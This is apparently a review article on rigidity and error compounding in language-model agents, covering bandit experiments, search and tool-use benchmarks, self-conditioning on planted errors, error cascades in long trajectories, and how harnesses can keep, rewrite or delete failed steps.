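*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements of rigidity. The researchers told DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5, all models from 2025 or earlier, to look for gold on Planet X or Planet Y. Before each choice, the model read a list of its previous visits and whether each had yielded 100 coins or nothing. It had to answer with a single character, so it could not reason in writing. In the equal condition, both planets paid 25% of the time. In the unequal condition, X paid 75% of the time and Y 25%.

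Each model played 200 runs of 100 trials in each condition, under four settings for randomness. The strictest setting used temperature 0 and a top-p of 0.5, which limits the model to the most likely tokens that together make up half of the total probability. The loosest used temperature 2 and no top-p limit. The table shows the results for the strictest setting.

| Condition | Measure | DeepSeek | Gemini-2.5 | GPT-4.1 |
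|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Switched after a loss | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| Equal | Runs with at least 80% of visits to one planet | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| Unequal | Switched after a loss | 2% | 1% | 10% |
| Unequal | Visits to the better planet | 95% | 98% | 96% |

A run with equal payoffs contains about 75 losses, so a 3% rate of switching after a loss means roughly two switches per run. If these had been spread evenly, fewer than half of the runs would have been as one-sided as they were, so most of the switching must have come early. Where a model settled also seems to have depended on its first payoffs. All three models almost always started with X, yet DeepSeek's visits were split about evenly between the planets across runs, so in many runs it must have left X after early losses, settled on Y and then hardly reacted to further losses.

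This behaviour lost the models no rewards on average in the equal condition, where every strategy averages 25. It lost them few in the unequal condition, where Gemini-2.5 earned 74.2 rewards and GPT-4.1 earned 73.2, compared with an average of 75 for a player who knew the better planet from the start. But X was both the better planet and the models' usual first choice, so a model that always answered X regardless of payoff would also have averaged 75. A version with Y as the better planet would show whether rigid models recover from a bad start.

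More randomness didn't produce useful exploration. At the most random setting, Gemini-2.5 switched after 51% of losses in the unequal condition, but also after 32% of wins. Its total reward fell to 50, which is what random choice would earn. Wang, Ward and Zhang attribute the drop to invalid answers, but these made up only about 2% of the output and could directly account for at most two lost rewards per run.

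### Does slow learning explain the repetition?

To explain the pattern, Wang, Ward and Zhang fitted the Rescorla-Wagner rule with one learning rate, A, and with both planets' values starting at 0. They combined it with the softmax rule, which turns values into choice probabilities:

P(choose Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ(V_Y − V_X)))

τ is the inverse temperature. At τ = 0 the choice is random, and as τ rises, the model becomes more likely to choose the planet with the higher value. In the equal condition, A was between 0.09 and 0.22 and τ was almost exactly 5. The researchers conclude that the models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically, and that small early differences therefore become fixed preferences.

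Whether τ = 5 means near-certain choice depends on the size of the rewards in the calculation. The prompts mentioned 100 coins, but the reported totals count each win as 1, and the fit also suggests 0/1 rewards. For Gemini-2.5 at the loosest setting in the unequal condition, τ was 0.93. If the values had settled near the true payoff rates of 0.75 and 0.25, the softmax rule would choose X 61% of the time, close to the observed 65%. With wins coded as 100, the gap between the values would be 50 and the model would practically never choose Y.

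With 0/1 rewards, the fitted rule is much less rigid than the models were. With a learning rate of 0.15 and τ = 5, one win raises the chosen planet's value from 0 to 0.15, and the chance of choosing it again is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.75)), or 68%. The fitted player would leave after almost a third of first wins, while the models almost never left after a win. Even if the chosen planet's value has settled at its true rate of 0.25 and the other is still at 0, the chance of staying is only 78%. To reach 97%, the two values would have to differ by 0.70, which is unlikely when both planets pay a quarter of the time.

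The fitting procedure did not allow τ to exceed 5, and the estimates were at or near that limit. A higher limit would bring the rule closer to the data but could not make it fit completely. Both values start at 0 and stay there until the first win, because a loss gives 0 + A(0 − 0) = 0. Until then, the rule predicts an even split for any τ, but the models almost always began with X.

The likely missing piece is perseveration, a tendency to repeat the last choice whatever its value, which Wang, Ward and Zhang themselves suggest adding. It would enter the formula as a bonus κ for the planet visited last:

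P(stay) = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ(V_last − V_other) − κ))

With a perseveration parameter of κ = 3.5, the model stays 97% of the time even if both values are equal. Its low rate of switching after losses would then be weak evidence of slow learning, since it could be doing something closer to repeating its earlier choices. Perseveration can't fully explain the behaviour, though, because a constant habit would spread the switches across the run. An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping each planet's wins and losses the same and changing only which planet is listed last. A model choosing by learned values would favour the same planet in both versions, while one choosing by habit would favour whichever planet was listed last.

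### How success narrows a search

An agent may stop looking for alternatives once a choice has worked. That choice may be sound, but the agent could miss a better one. An agent may also keep a choice that has failed repeatedly, in which case each further attempt is wasted.

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one agent improve the design of an image classifier over about ten weeks and a hundred experiments. The agent kept each change that improved accuracy and undid the others. Safdar and Saadeldin describe its behaviour as success-chasing, meaning it preferred new ideas close to the last one that had worked. In the second and third phases, every proposal extended the current best design, and the agent never went back to an earlier branch. It also left several directions listed in its instructions untried until people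 prompted it.

The clearest example comes from the last phase, when the agent found a change to one component that raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%. Its next five experiments were variations on that change, and all failed. The agent repeatedly wrote in its notes that it should move to a fundamentally different kind of component, then proposed another variation. The original gain was small enough to be partly luck, but the agent never suggested repeating a design with different random seeds to check.

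Safdar and Saadeldin caution that their workflow probably caused most of this. A rule that keeps improvements and discards everything else is a hill-climbing algorithm, and any agent that follows it will look greedy. When they gave the agent access to research papers and permission to change code, the share of proposals that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, with the same underlying model. The workflow less easily explains why, after a bold idea failed, the agent made only cautious proposals for several turns, although the rules allowed another bold one. All of this comes from a single run without a comparison, so attributing some behaviors to the workflow and others to the model is a hypothesis.

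*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that past results keep an agent searching in the same area. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched seven sets of real measurements for the best candidate, such as a protein variant or a combination of chemicals for a reaction. In each of ten rounds, the model proposed a batch of three to ten experiments and then saw the results. The prompt listed everything tested so far.

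The models' proposals clustered around the candidates already in the prompt. With reasoning on, their proposals stayed closer to past candidates than those of every statistical method in the comparison except one, which changes a single component of the best candidate so far. The models mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning texts, but a stronger stated intention to explore did not lead to rarer or more novel proposals. Explicitly instructing the models to explore had no effect on any measure of exploration.

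Akke and colleagues then removed the past results from the prompt. The models could still use them indirectly, through a statistical tool trained on all the data that predicted how good each untested candidate was and how uncertain that prediction was. Models with both the tool and the list of results still avoided uncertain candidates. With only the tool, they chose candidates about as uncertain as those Thompson sampling chose, and their stated intentions matched their choices more closely.

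Removing the results improved performance on some datasets and worsened it on others, with no clear difference overall, perhaps because staying close to known candidates is a good strategy when good candidates resemble one another. The change in exploration may come partly from the tool, because the model depends more on the tool's recommendations when it has no list of results. Because the list contained both good and bad results, the experiment doesn't show that successes in particular caused the clustering.

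The same study distinguishes rigid actions from rigid beliefs. A second language model read the first model's reasoning and estimated which candidates it believed in. On average, a rational agent's beliefs should move as much as its uncertainty falls. The models' beliefs moved more than that in every round, and the first results moved them about three times as much as later ones. So the models reacted too strongly to new results, yet searched too close to those results. Telling such an agent to take its latest results more seriously could make the problem worse.

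### Following a path that has failed

Search agents can show rigidity despite failure by reading the pages that an unsuitable query returned instead of writing a new query. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with IBIS, which contains 245 cases in which every search result is irrelevant and the agent should write a new query, and 209 in which at least one result is worth opening. In agentic mode, the context shows the model making the search itself, while in observer mode the same results appear as information from outside. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

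| Model | Irrelevant results: agentic → observer | Relevant results: agentic → observer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66% → 87% | 98% → 90% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68% → 82% | 95% → 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% → 62% | 98% → 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% → 59% | 98% → 86% |
| GPT-4o | 4% → 25% | 100% → 92% |
| Qwen3-max | 26% → 41% | 98% → 97% |

The model was more likely to open a page when the search was shown as its own, whether or not the page was useful. This helps a little when the results are good and does much more harm when they are bad. In a separate manual review of GPT-4.1's work on GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants, Zhang and colleagues found that the agent followed irrelevant results after 24% of its searches. This led to a wrong conclusion in 13.5% of the subtasks it had divided the questions into.

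Zhang and colleagues conclude that models lose objectivity about their own actions. But observer mode also removes the tool call from the transcript. In an ordinary transcript, a page visit usually follows a search, so the model may just be continuing a familiar sequence. Xiao and Yu (2026) avoided this problem in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* by keeping the transcript format fixed and changing only whether the prompt described the earlier work as the agent's own or someone else's. Across ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, they found no detectable difference in how often the agent changed direction.

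Xiao and Yu did find that the content of failed work matters. Their agents answered questions about invented worlds of 19 to 29 short documents, with 12 tool calls for each question. Before an agent began, Xiao and Yu filled its context with either ten steps of searching along a dead end or ten neutral steps of the same structure and length. They then checked whether any of the agent's own searches returned mainly documents from the productive line of inquiry. After the neutral history, eight of the nine models in this part of the study found that line every time. After the dead end, the success rate was 15 percentage points lower for Opus 5, 8 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was 63.5 points lower for Qwen3-Next, an open-weight model, and unchanged for MiniMax M2.5.

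This result is good evidence that a record of failure can keep even recent models on the wrong path, although the effect on most of them is modest. It also weakens the idea that agents stay on a path because they have invested in it. The dead-end history is full of names and search terms from the wrong line of inquiry, and an agent that draws its next query from them will continue along that line whether it or another agent did the earlier work. IBIS and this experiment don't directly contradict each other, since IBIS tests mostly older models on a single decision, while Xiao and Yu's agents had 12 calls in which to recover.

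Sometimes an agent keeps a mistaken belief even when the evidence against it is in its context. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) collected 100 cases from the household simulation ALFWorld in which an agent overlooked what it had just observed, typically by continuing to look for an object, such as a knife, that was lying on the table. The researchers asked the model yes-or-no questions at each stage and compared the probabilities of the two answers. After the agent acted, the model gave the wrong answer a higher probability, and the observation shifted the probabilities only slightly towards the correct one. When the researchers added a plain description of the actual situation to the context, the model answered correctly and completed more of the tasks. Because they selected cases in which the agent had ignored an observation, the results show how such errors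 unfold but not how common they are.

### When sticking pays

Sticking with an early choice is a fault only if the world has changed or the choice was bad to begin with. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in one environment where they should discard what they had learned and another where they should keep using it. The agents had 28 tools with meaningless names such as "fn_efc8" and had to work out by trial and error what each one did. Each episode had five consecutive tasks, and each model attempted 20 episodes.

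In the changing environment, seven of the 28 names moved to different tools between one task and the next. Toh and colleagues counted how often an agent called an outdated name. Some of these calls are unavoidable because an agent can discover a change only by using an old name. Each task needed four tools and a quarter of the names had moved, so about one outdated call per task is reasonable. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 0.9, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 2.3 and Qwen 3.6 27B averaged 3.7. In one episode, Qwen kept calling a tool that no longer searched files, trying one file pattern after another because the tool returned an empty list instead of an error.

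Extra outdated calls didn't always prevent success. Sonnet 5 completed all 20 episodes, two more than Gemini 3.5 Flash, because it searched until it found the right tool. Each wrong result contained a clue to where the missing tool had gone. Following these clues would have taken about four extra calls per task on average, but Sonnet 5 used about 32.

In the other environment, the names stayed the same but 15% of valid calls failed at random with a timeout message. The agent should have retried these calls, especially as failures did not count against its budget. Sonnet 5 retried immediately after 72% of the timeouts and completed every episode. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open-weight model, never retried immediately and returned to the same call later in only 21% of cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had been quick to drop outdated names, retried immediately after only 13% of timeouts and completed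 17 of the 20 episodes. In these two models at least, readiness to abandon a tool helped when the tools had really changed but hurt when calls failed at random.

Toh and colleagues also combined the moving names and random timeouts with tight time limits on some tasks. Sonnet 5's outdated calls rose to 5.3 per task and it completed no episodes, while Gemini 3.5 Flash completed five. The time limits make it impossible to say how much of this came from persistence.

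A short calculation shows how many times an agent should try the same name when it can't tell the two kinds of failure apart. Suppose a quarter of the names have moved, a moved name always fails, and a valid one fails 15% of the time with the same message. After one failure, the chance that the name has moved is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.15), or 69%. After two failures, it is 94%. One retry is therefore reasonable if a call uses few resources, but a third attempt seldom is. In this test, the timeout messages showed the cause, so the agents didn't need to count failures.

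## Why errors in the record lead to more errors

In a bandit task, even the best arm sometimes loses, so a losing choice isn't necessarily a mistake. But most steps in an agent's work, such as editing a line or copying a figure, can be done correctly or incorrectly. Long tasks contain many such steps, so a small change in the error rate has a large effect on whether the agent finishes. If mistakes in the record make new ones more likely, the error rate will rise during the task.

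### Small error rates over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps don't affect one another, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing H steps is then p^H. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set this equal to a chosen success rate s and solve for the length:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error (ln(0.5)/ln(0.99)). Halving the error rate to 0.5% doubles that to about 138 steps, and reducing it to 0.1% raises it to about 693.

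If an agent's error rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with every step, it reaches 1.9% at step 10 and 3.7% at step 28. The chance of having made no mistake is 51% after 28 steps and 49% after 29. The agent therefore has an even chance of completing about 28 steps without a mistake, compared with 69 if the error rate stayed at 1%, although it is still more than 96% likely to get step 28 right.

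*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the same figure of 69 steps but treats it only as a baseline, because real agents can recover from mistakes and the steps of one run may depend on each other.

Success rates on whole tasks don't show whether the error rate rises during a task. The evaluation group METR has estimated how agents' success rate falls as tasks get longer, measuring length by the time a person needs. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concludes from such data that an agent's hazard, its chance of failing at the next moment if it hasn't failed yet, probably falls during a task. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a mixture of tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose half of all tasks have an error rate of 1% per step and half have 5%. The average is 3% at the start. After 50 steps, the average among runs without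 a mistake is about 1.5%, because most of those runs are on the easier tasks, even though the rate never changed within any task. The same effect could hide a real rise within tasks.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues therefore built a task in which every step is easy and the model needs no plan. The prompt lists 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "doubt" (−64), the correct answers are 88 and 24. The model must reply with only the total, so it can't reason in writing.

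Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models of 4 to 27 billion each ran the task 100 times. All except the smallest model in each family got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. If accuracy were constant, this would happen only if the model got 95.5% or fewer of its turns right, well below the models' accuracy on the first turn. Accuracy on individual turns did fall as the runs went on.

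A turn counts as correct if the model adds the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Each error therefore counts only once, and the decline in accuracy reflects new errors rather than old ones carried forward.

The models looked up numbers almost perfectly over long runs, and they added pairs of numbers almost perfectly too. When they received the numbers directly and only had to keep a running total, their accuracy declined slowly. It declined much faster when they also had to look up the numbers. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports a test of the same Qwen3 models on an even simpler task, raising a counter by one at each step. The models stayed accurate on this task where they had failed to keep the running total. Error rates therefore don't always rise on long tasks, and the difficulty of each step probably affects how soon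 they do.

### Histories with planted errors

Accuracy may decline because models handle long contexts worse whatever they contain, or because earlier mistakes lead to new ones. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. A history with no errors shows the effect of length. Because the other histories have the same number of turns, any further drop in accuracy must come from the errors.

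Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at turn 1 even with an error-free history, and it fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this further drop self-conditioning, meaning that a model's own earlier errors in the context raise its error rate. They plot the size of the effect but don't give exact figures in the text.

Larger models stayed accurate over more turns. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But planted errors lowered their accuracy too, and Sinha and colleagues found no sign that larger models are less prone to self-conditioning.

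The scoring rule might explain a little of this. A model that noticed a wrong total and corrected it would not have added the new number to the displayed total, so its answer would probably count as a mistake. But without reasoning, the models could hardly have recalculated a total from dozens of earlier turns. The Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models failed when a turn required them to add just two numbers, and Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 could not add more than six.

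### Continuing the pattern in the context

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from language models' training. For much of its training, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Text that already contains many mistakes is more likely to contain another, so a model that predicts text well will tend to produce one when continuing such text.

An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 90% of documents come from careful writers, who get 1% of their answers wrong, and 10% come from careless writers, who get 20% wrong. A reader who knows these figures can use the first twenty answers in a document to calculate which kind of writer is more likely to have written it and how likely the next answer is to be wrong.

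| Wrong answers among the first 20 | Chance that the writer is careless | Predicted error rate for the next answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 49% | 10% |
| 3 | 96% | 19% |

Each prediction is correct as a forecast of what the writer will do, and it becomes harmful only when a model uses it to choose its own next answer. The same skill lets a model learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. This may be why size doesn't help, since a larger model is better at matching its output to the context, including the mistakes in it.

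*Feedback That Backfires* cites a 2022 finding by Xu and colleagues that a model becomes more likely to produce a sentence the more often the context contains it. In the running-sum task, though, the model makes new mistakes with new numbers, so literal copying can't be the whole explanation. Planting errors in the history shows that its content affects what the model does next, but doesn't show that this happens because the model is continuing a pattern.

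### Do thinking models escape?

If the habit comes from predicting text, training a model to succeed at tasks should weaken it. Thinking models provide a partial test of this. Companies train them with reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before they answer, and the software normally removes this reasoning from the context before the next turn. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were no more likely to make a mistake at turn 100 when the history contained errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

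Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations: reinforcement learning may make a model aim for the right answer instead of the likely one, or the model may benefit from considering each turn afresh, without its old reasoning in view. When they read the models' reasoning, they found no references to earlier answers. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step was not enough, since Gemma 3 models given this instruction still made more mistakes as the share of planted errors rose. However, the researchers had to add artificial reasoning for every earlier turn to the Gemma models' histories, because the models stopped reasoning without it. The comparison therefore can't show which explanation is right.

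A thinking model can also get around errors in its old totals by ignoring them and adding up all the words again. GPT-5 could sum 2,176 numbers in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. Agents often can't start over this way. For example, an agent that has changed forty files can't work out their current state by rereading its instructions.

Later work found that thinking models are not immune to all errors in their context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two incorrect solutions to the problem they were about to solve and told them to check each solution first. The table shows accuracy on 60 problems from four sets of competition mathematics, as a simple average over the sets.

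| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% | 45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% | 21% |

When given a single wrong solution, the two leading models lost only 2 to 3 points, while the others lost 14 to 33. Extra length is unlikely to be the main reason, because correct solutions in the same place generally raised accuracy. Telling the models that the earlier solution was wrong did not remove the effect on most of the test sets. In the Game of 24, where each answer is a tree of arithmetic operations, the models' answers resembled the wrong solution more closely when the models had been given it than when they had not, though they were not simply copying it.

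Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B appear in both studies, so the difference must come from the tasks. In the running-sum task, an old answer is just a number and gives no information about the next word on the list. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the wrong solution is for the same problem the model has to solve, and it contains steps the model can reuse. Thinking seems to protect a model better from a history of errors than from a plausible wrong approach to the current problem, and an agent's record may contain both.

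A repeated mistake harms performance more than a single one. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested three small models (2 to 4 billion parameters) on conversations in which a user asks the same question several times and the model gives the same wrong answer each time, with no feedback. As the number of wrong answers rose from one to five, performance fell by at least a further 14%. In a separate test, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 38% of their performance on spatial reasoning problems and 40% on coding when the context contained a mistake. An agent usually gets an error message, but nothing in these conversations marks the answers as wrong, so a model might reasonably take them as accepted.

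None of these tests gave the model an environment to act in. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, make the same objection to earlier work on self-conditioning. An agent's mistake leaves a trace in files or databases as well as in the text. In their experiments with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, editing the record to look error-free could lower success when the mistake remained in the environment.

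In Xiao and Yu's experiment with search agents, a record of dead-end searches made Claude Opus 5 less likely to find the productive line of inquiry. This also shows that failed work in the context still affects recent models. But neither experiment directly tested the Qwen3 result, which would require varying the share of errors in an agent's record with thinking switched on and off.

### Failed actions in a household simulation

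*The Cost of Failure* studies conditions closer to those of a working agent. Wang and colleagues measure the failures in a record by error token density, the share of its tokens that belong to failed actions and the resulting error messages. For example, a 2,000-token record with three rejected commands, each taking up 100 tokens including its error message, has a density of 15%.

The measure depends on the amount of text, so one long error report can outweigh several short ones. It also covers only failures that the environment reports, so an agent that carries the wrong object to the wrong room without triggering an error has a density of zero.

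In ordinary runs on ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 40.1% to 6.7% as error density rose. Most of that fall came with the first few errors, since the rate was only 11.7% to 16.7% at densities above zero and below 40%. If the error text lowered success in proportion to its share of the context, we would expect a more gradual decline. The sudden drop fits better with the idea that errors are a sign of a hard task.

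The matched insertions avoid this problem. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, from inserting failed actions and from inserting neutral text of the same length. The first figure in each cell is for insertions a quarter of the way through a run, and the second is for insertions halfway through.

| Turns inserted | Failed actions | Neutral text | Extra loss from failure content |
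|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 / −4.3 | −0.9 / −2.3 | 3.8 / 2.0 |
| 2 | −5.7 / −6.0 | −3.8 / −3.0 | 1.9 / 3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 / −8.8 | −5.6 / −5.9 | 2.6 / 2.9 |

With three inserted turns, about two thirds of the loss comes from the added text itself and one third from the failures it describes. This agrees with earlier findings, listed in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, that models do worse with longer inputs even when the extra material is blank space. But when a single turn is inserted early, neutral text accounts for only a fifth of the loss.

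The extra loss from failure content does not clearly grow with the number of failures, whereas accuracy in the running-sum task fell as errors increased. Three failures may be too few to show a trend, or the first failure may cause most of the loss. Wang and colleagues repeated the early insertions three times and got similar results. One failure lowered success by 4.6 points on average (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 5.5), and one neutral turn lowered it by 0.9 points (0.3 to 1.5). The repeats used the same tasks, so these intervals don't measure how much the result would vary on other tasks.

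The experiment also measures whether the agent completes the task, not whether its next action fails, so it doesn't show whether the inserted failures led to further failures, as self-conditioning predicts, or distracted the agent from the goal in some other way. Qwen3-8B could write at most 256 tokens per turn in its ordinary runs. If the same limit applied after the insertions, the model had little room for the long reasoning that protected it in the running-sum task.

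Removing one failed turn raised success only slightly, but removing the latest two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points. Only runs with at least two failures qualify for the larger deletion, so the two results come from different sets of runs. Some of the runs with two or more failures may already have been in a loop. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that tries an unavailable action and then makes one invalid attempt after another. Removing two near-identical attempts from such a loop could help far more than inserting two unrelated failures would hurt a run that was going well.

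Wang and colleagues also compared runs with and without errors across three environments, using five models in each. Runs with errors succeeded less often in all 15 cases. On ALFWorld, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 78.1% of its runs without errors and 27.8% of its runs with them. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 60.2% and 42.9%. Nobody intervened in these runs, so the figures show only an association between errors and failure. They are also hard to compare between models, because Claude Sonnet 4 made errors in 77% of its runs and Gemini 3 Flash in only 5%.

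If failures in the record are harmful, an agent can benefit from making fewer of them. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen models with two scores for each attempt, one for completing the task and one for the share of tool calls that ran without an error. They compared each score with those of other attempts at the same task, then combined the two. After this training, Qwen3-8B's success rate on ALFWorld was 41.2%, compared with 31.2% after training on task success alone. Its average error token density was 2.8%, compared with 8.7%. This doesn't prove that having fewer failures in the record caused the gain, because an agent that wastes fewer of its 20 turns will complete more tasks anyway.

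### Mistakes in longer trajectories

ALFWorld tasks are short and simple compared with professional work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines longer trajectories from programming and computer-use benchmarks, which average 28 and 33 steps and run to a maximum of 200. The data include Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models. People labelled each step as correct or incorrect. They counted a step as incorrect only if it was a decision to change something, was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and led away from any path that could still solve the task.

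A language model then sorted 6,967 mistakes from failed runs into fresh ones, which the paper calls root faults, and consequences of earlier mistakes, which it calls cascades. Fresh mistakes made up 58% of the total in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third. Among reasoning errors, 69% were fresh, compared with only 35% of faulty actions, such as invalid commands and repeated attempts. Many of the failures in an agent's record therefore result from a mistaken belief several steps earlier.

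The step labels alone show that errors cluster strongly. In programming, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. If these rates held throughout a run, a burst of errors would last 1.7 steps on average in programming and 2.4 in computer use, and the overall error rate would level off at about 5% and 11%, respectively. Errors can therefore cluster strongly even if the error rate doesn't keep rising with every step.

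These figures can't show that the text of earlier mistakes causes later ones. A wrong step can damage the environment, and an agent that has deleted a needed file will run into more problems whether or not the context mentions the deletion. Hard tasks also make both the first error and later ones more likely.

The share of fresh mistakes also falls partly because of how they are defined. An agent's first mistake must count as fresh because no earlier mistake could have caused it, while a late mistake has many possible causes. The labels are uncertain too. When a second language model judged which mistakes were fresh and which were consequences of earlier ones, its agreement with the first model was only moderate (a kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

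Sinha and colleagues tried to make a more direct estimate by reading an existing collection of failed trajectories. They looked for explanations in which the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes or misjudged its progress because of its own previous output. This description fitted about 20% of the failures on GAIA's research questions, 33% in a simulated online shop and 48% on ALFWorld. These figures are rough because an agent may repeat a mistake for reasons unrelated to seeing the earlier one in its context.

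Comparing repeated runs of the same task rules out some other explanations for why errors follow errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of tool use which found that, for the same model and task, a call that departed from the usual sequence was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be followed by another departure. It also reports that edits by an older programming agent built on GPT-4 eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, also found that errors in a customer-service simulation came closer together than independent errors would.

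Errors don't always make later ones harder to handle. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents that had recovered from one error without help recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of a different type. The record of a mistake may help the agent when it also contains the solution. Even the comparison of repeated runs can't separate the effect of the text from that of the environment, since a departure from the usual sequence changes both.

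## Whether to keep, rewrite or delete the record of a failure

A failed step is useful evidence because it rules out one action, and the error message often gives the reason. But the record also contains the failed action word for word, so the model may copy it and fail again. Harness designers have several options, all with drawbacks. Deleting the record, for example, keeps the model from copying the action but also removes the evidence.

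| Option | What the agent reads next | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the step | The failed action and its error message | Nothing, but the text to copy remains |
| Shorten the history | A summary, or only the latest steps (a sliding window) | Details, including records of finished work |
| Replace the step with a lesson | Advice on what to do differently | The evidence behind the advice |
| Delete the step | The context as it was before the failure | The warning, and any sign of what the action changed |
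| Restart | The original task | Everything learned so far |

### Small models that repeat a failed call

In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with twelve tools, such as a calendar and a contact list. Every model received the same faulty tool calls. Gumaan measured how likely the model was to write each call before and after the context contained it and its error message:

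G = log P(failed call | context before) − log P(failed call | context with the failure)

A positive G means the record makes the failed call less likely. G was negative for all six models and averaged −1.03 per token, so the record made each token of the failed call about 2.8 times as likely on average. When the choice was limited to the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls, the record raised the probability of the failed call from 6% to 54%.

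The word-for-word repeats described earlier came almost entirely from one family of models. The three SmolLM2 models repeated the failed call on 27% to 43% of items, Qwen2.5-0.5B on 3%, and Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B on none. The record made the failed call more likely in every model, but in the three models outside the SmolLM2 family it rarely or never made that call the most likely output.

Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral "Call recorded". The presence of the call alone accounted for 83% of the effect, so these models were mostly reacting to the words of the call, not to its failure. Other changes to the record support this conclusion. The table shows how much each one changed the log-probability of repeating the call, compared with the ordinary record and averaged over two of the models. A change of 1 multiplies or divides the probability by 2.7.

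| Change to the record | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|
| Error message cut to a category name | −0.3 (not clearly different from 0) |
| Error message expanded with a hint | −0.2 (not clearly different from 0) |
| Instruction not to repeat failed calls | +0.1 (not clearly different from 0) |
| Error message that quotes the failed call | +0.7 |
| Same failure recorded twice | +3.3 |
| Same failure recorded three times | +4.0 |
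| Call replaced by a description of the error | −16.4 |
| Call replaced by "attempt 1 failed" | −18.6 |

The bare notice suppressed the call at least as well as the description did. But only the description helps the agent write a correct call, and this measure doesn't capture that benefit.

Gumaan also let Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 tasks, taking up to six steps on each. The repeat rate is the share of failed actions that were exact copies of an earlier failed action in the same run.

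| Treatment of a failed step | Tasks solved | Repeat rate | Runs ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Keep it and tell the model not to repeat it | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Keep it and block the model from writing it again | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Replace the call with a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Delete it | 33% | 80% | 67% |

Deleting the failed step led to by far the most repetition and solved two fewer tasks than keeping it. Deletion restores the exact context that produced the failure, and the model always chose its most likely next token, so it made the same call again. An agent that makes the same failed call six times has a repeat rate of 83%, so the 80% rate with deletion is close to the worst possible. Gumaan points out that an agent that samples its output with some randomness could make a different call.

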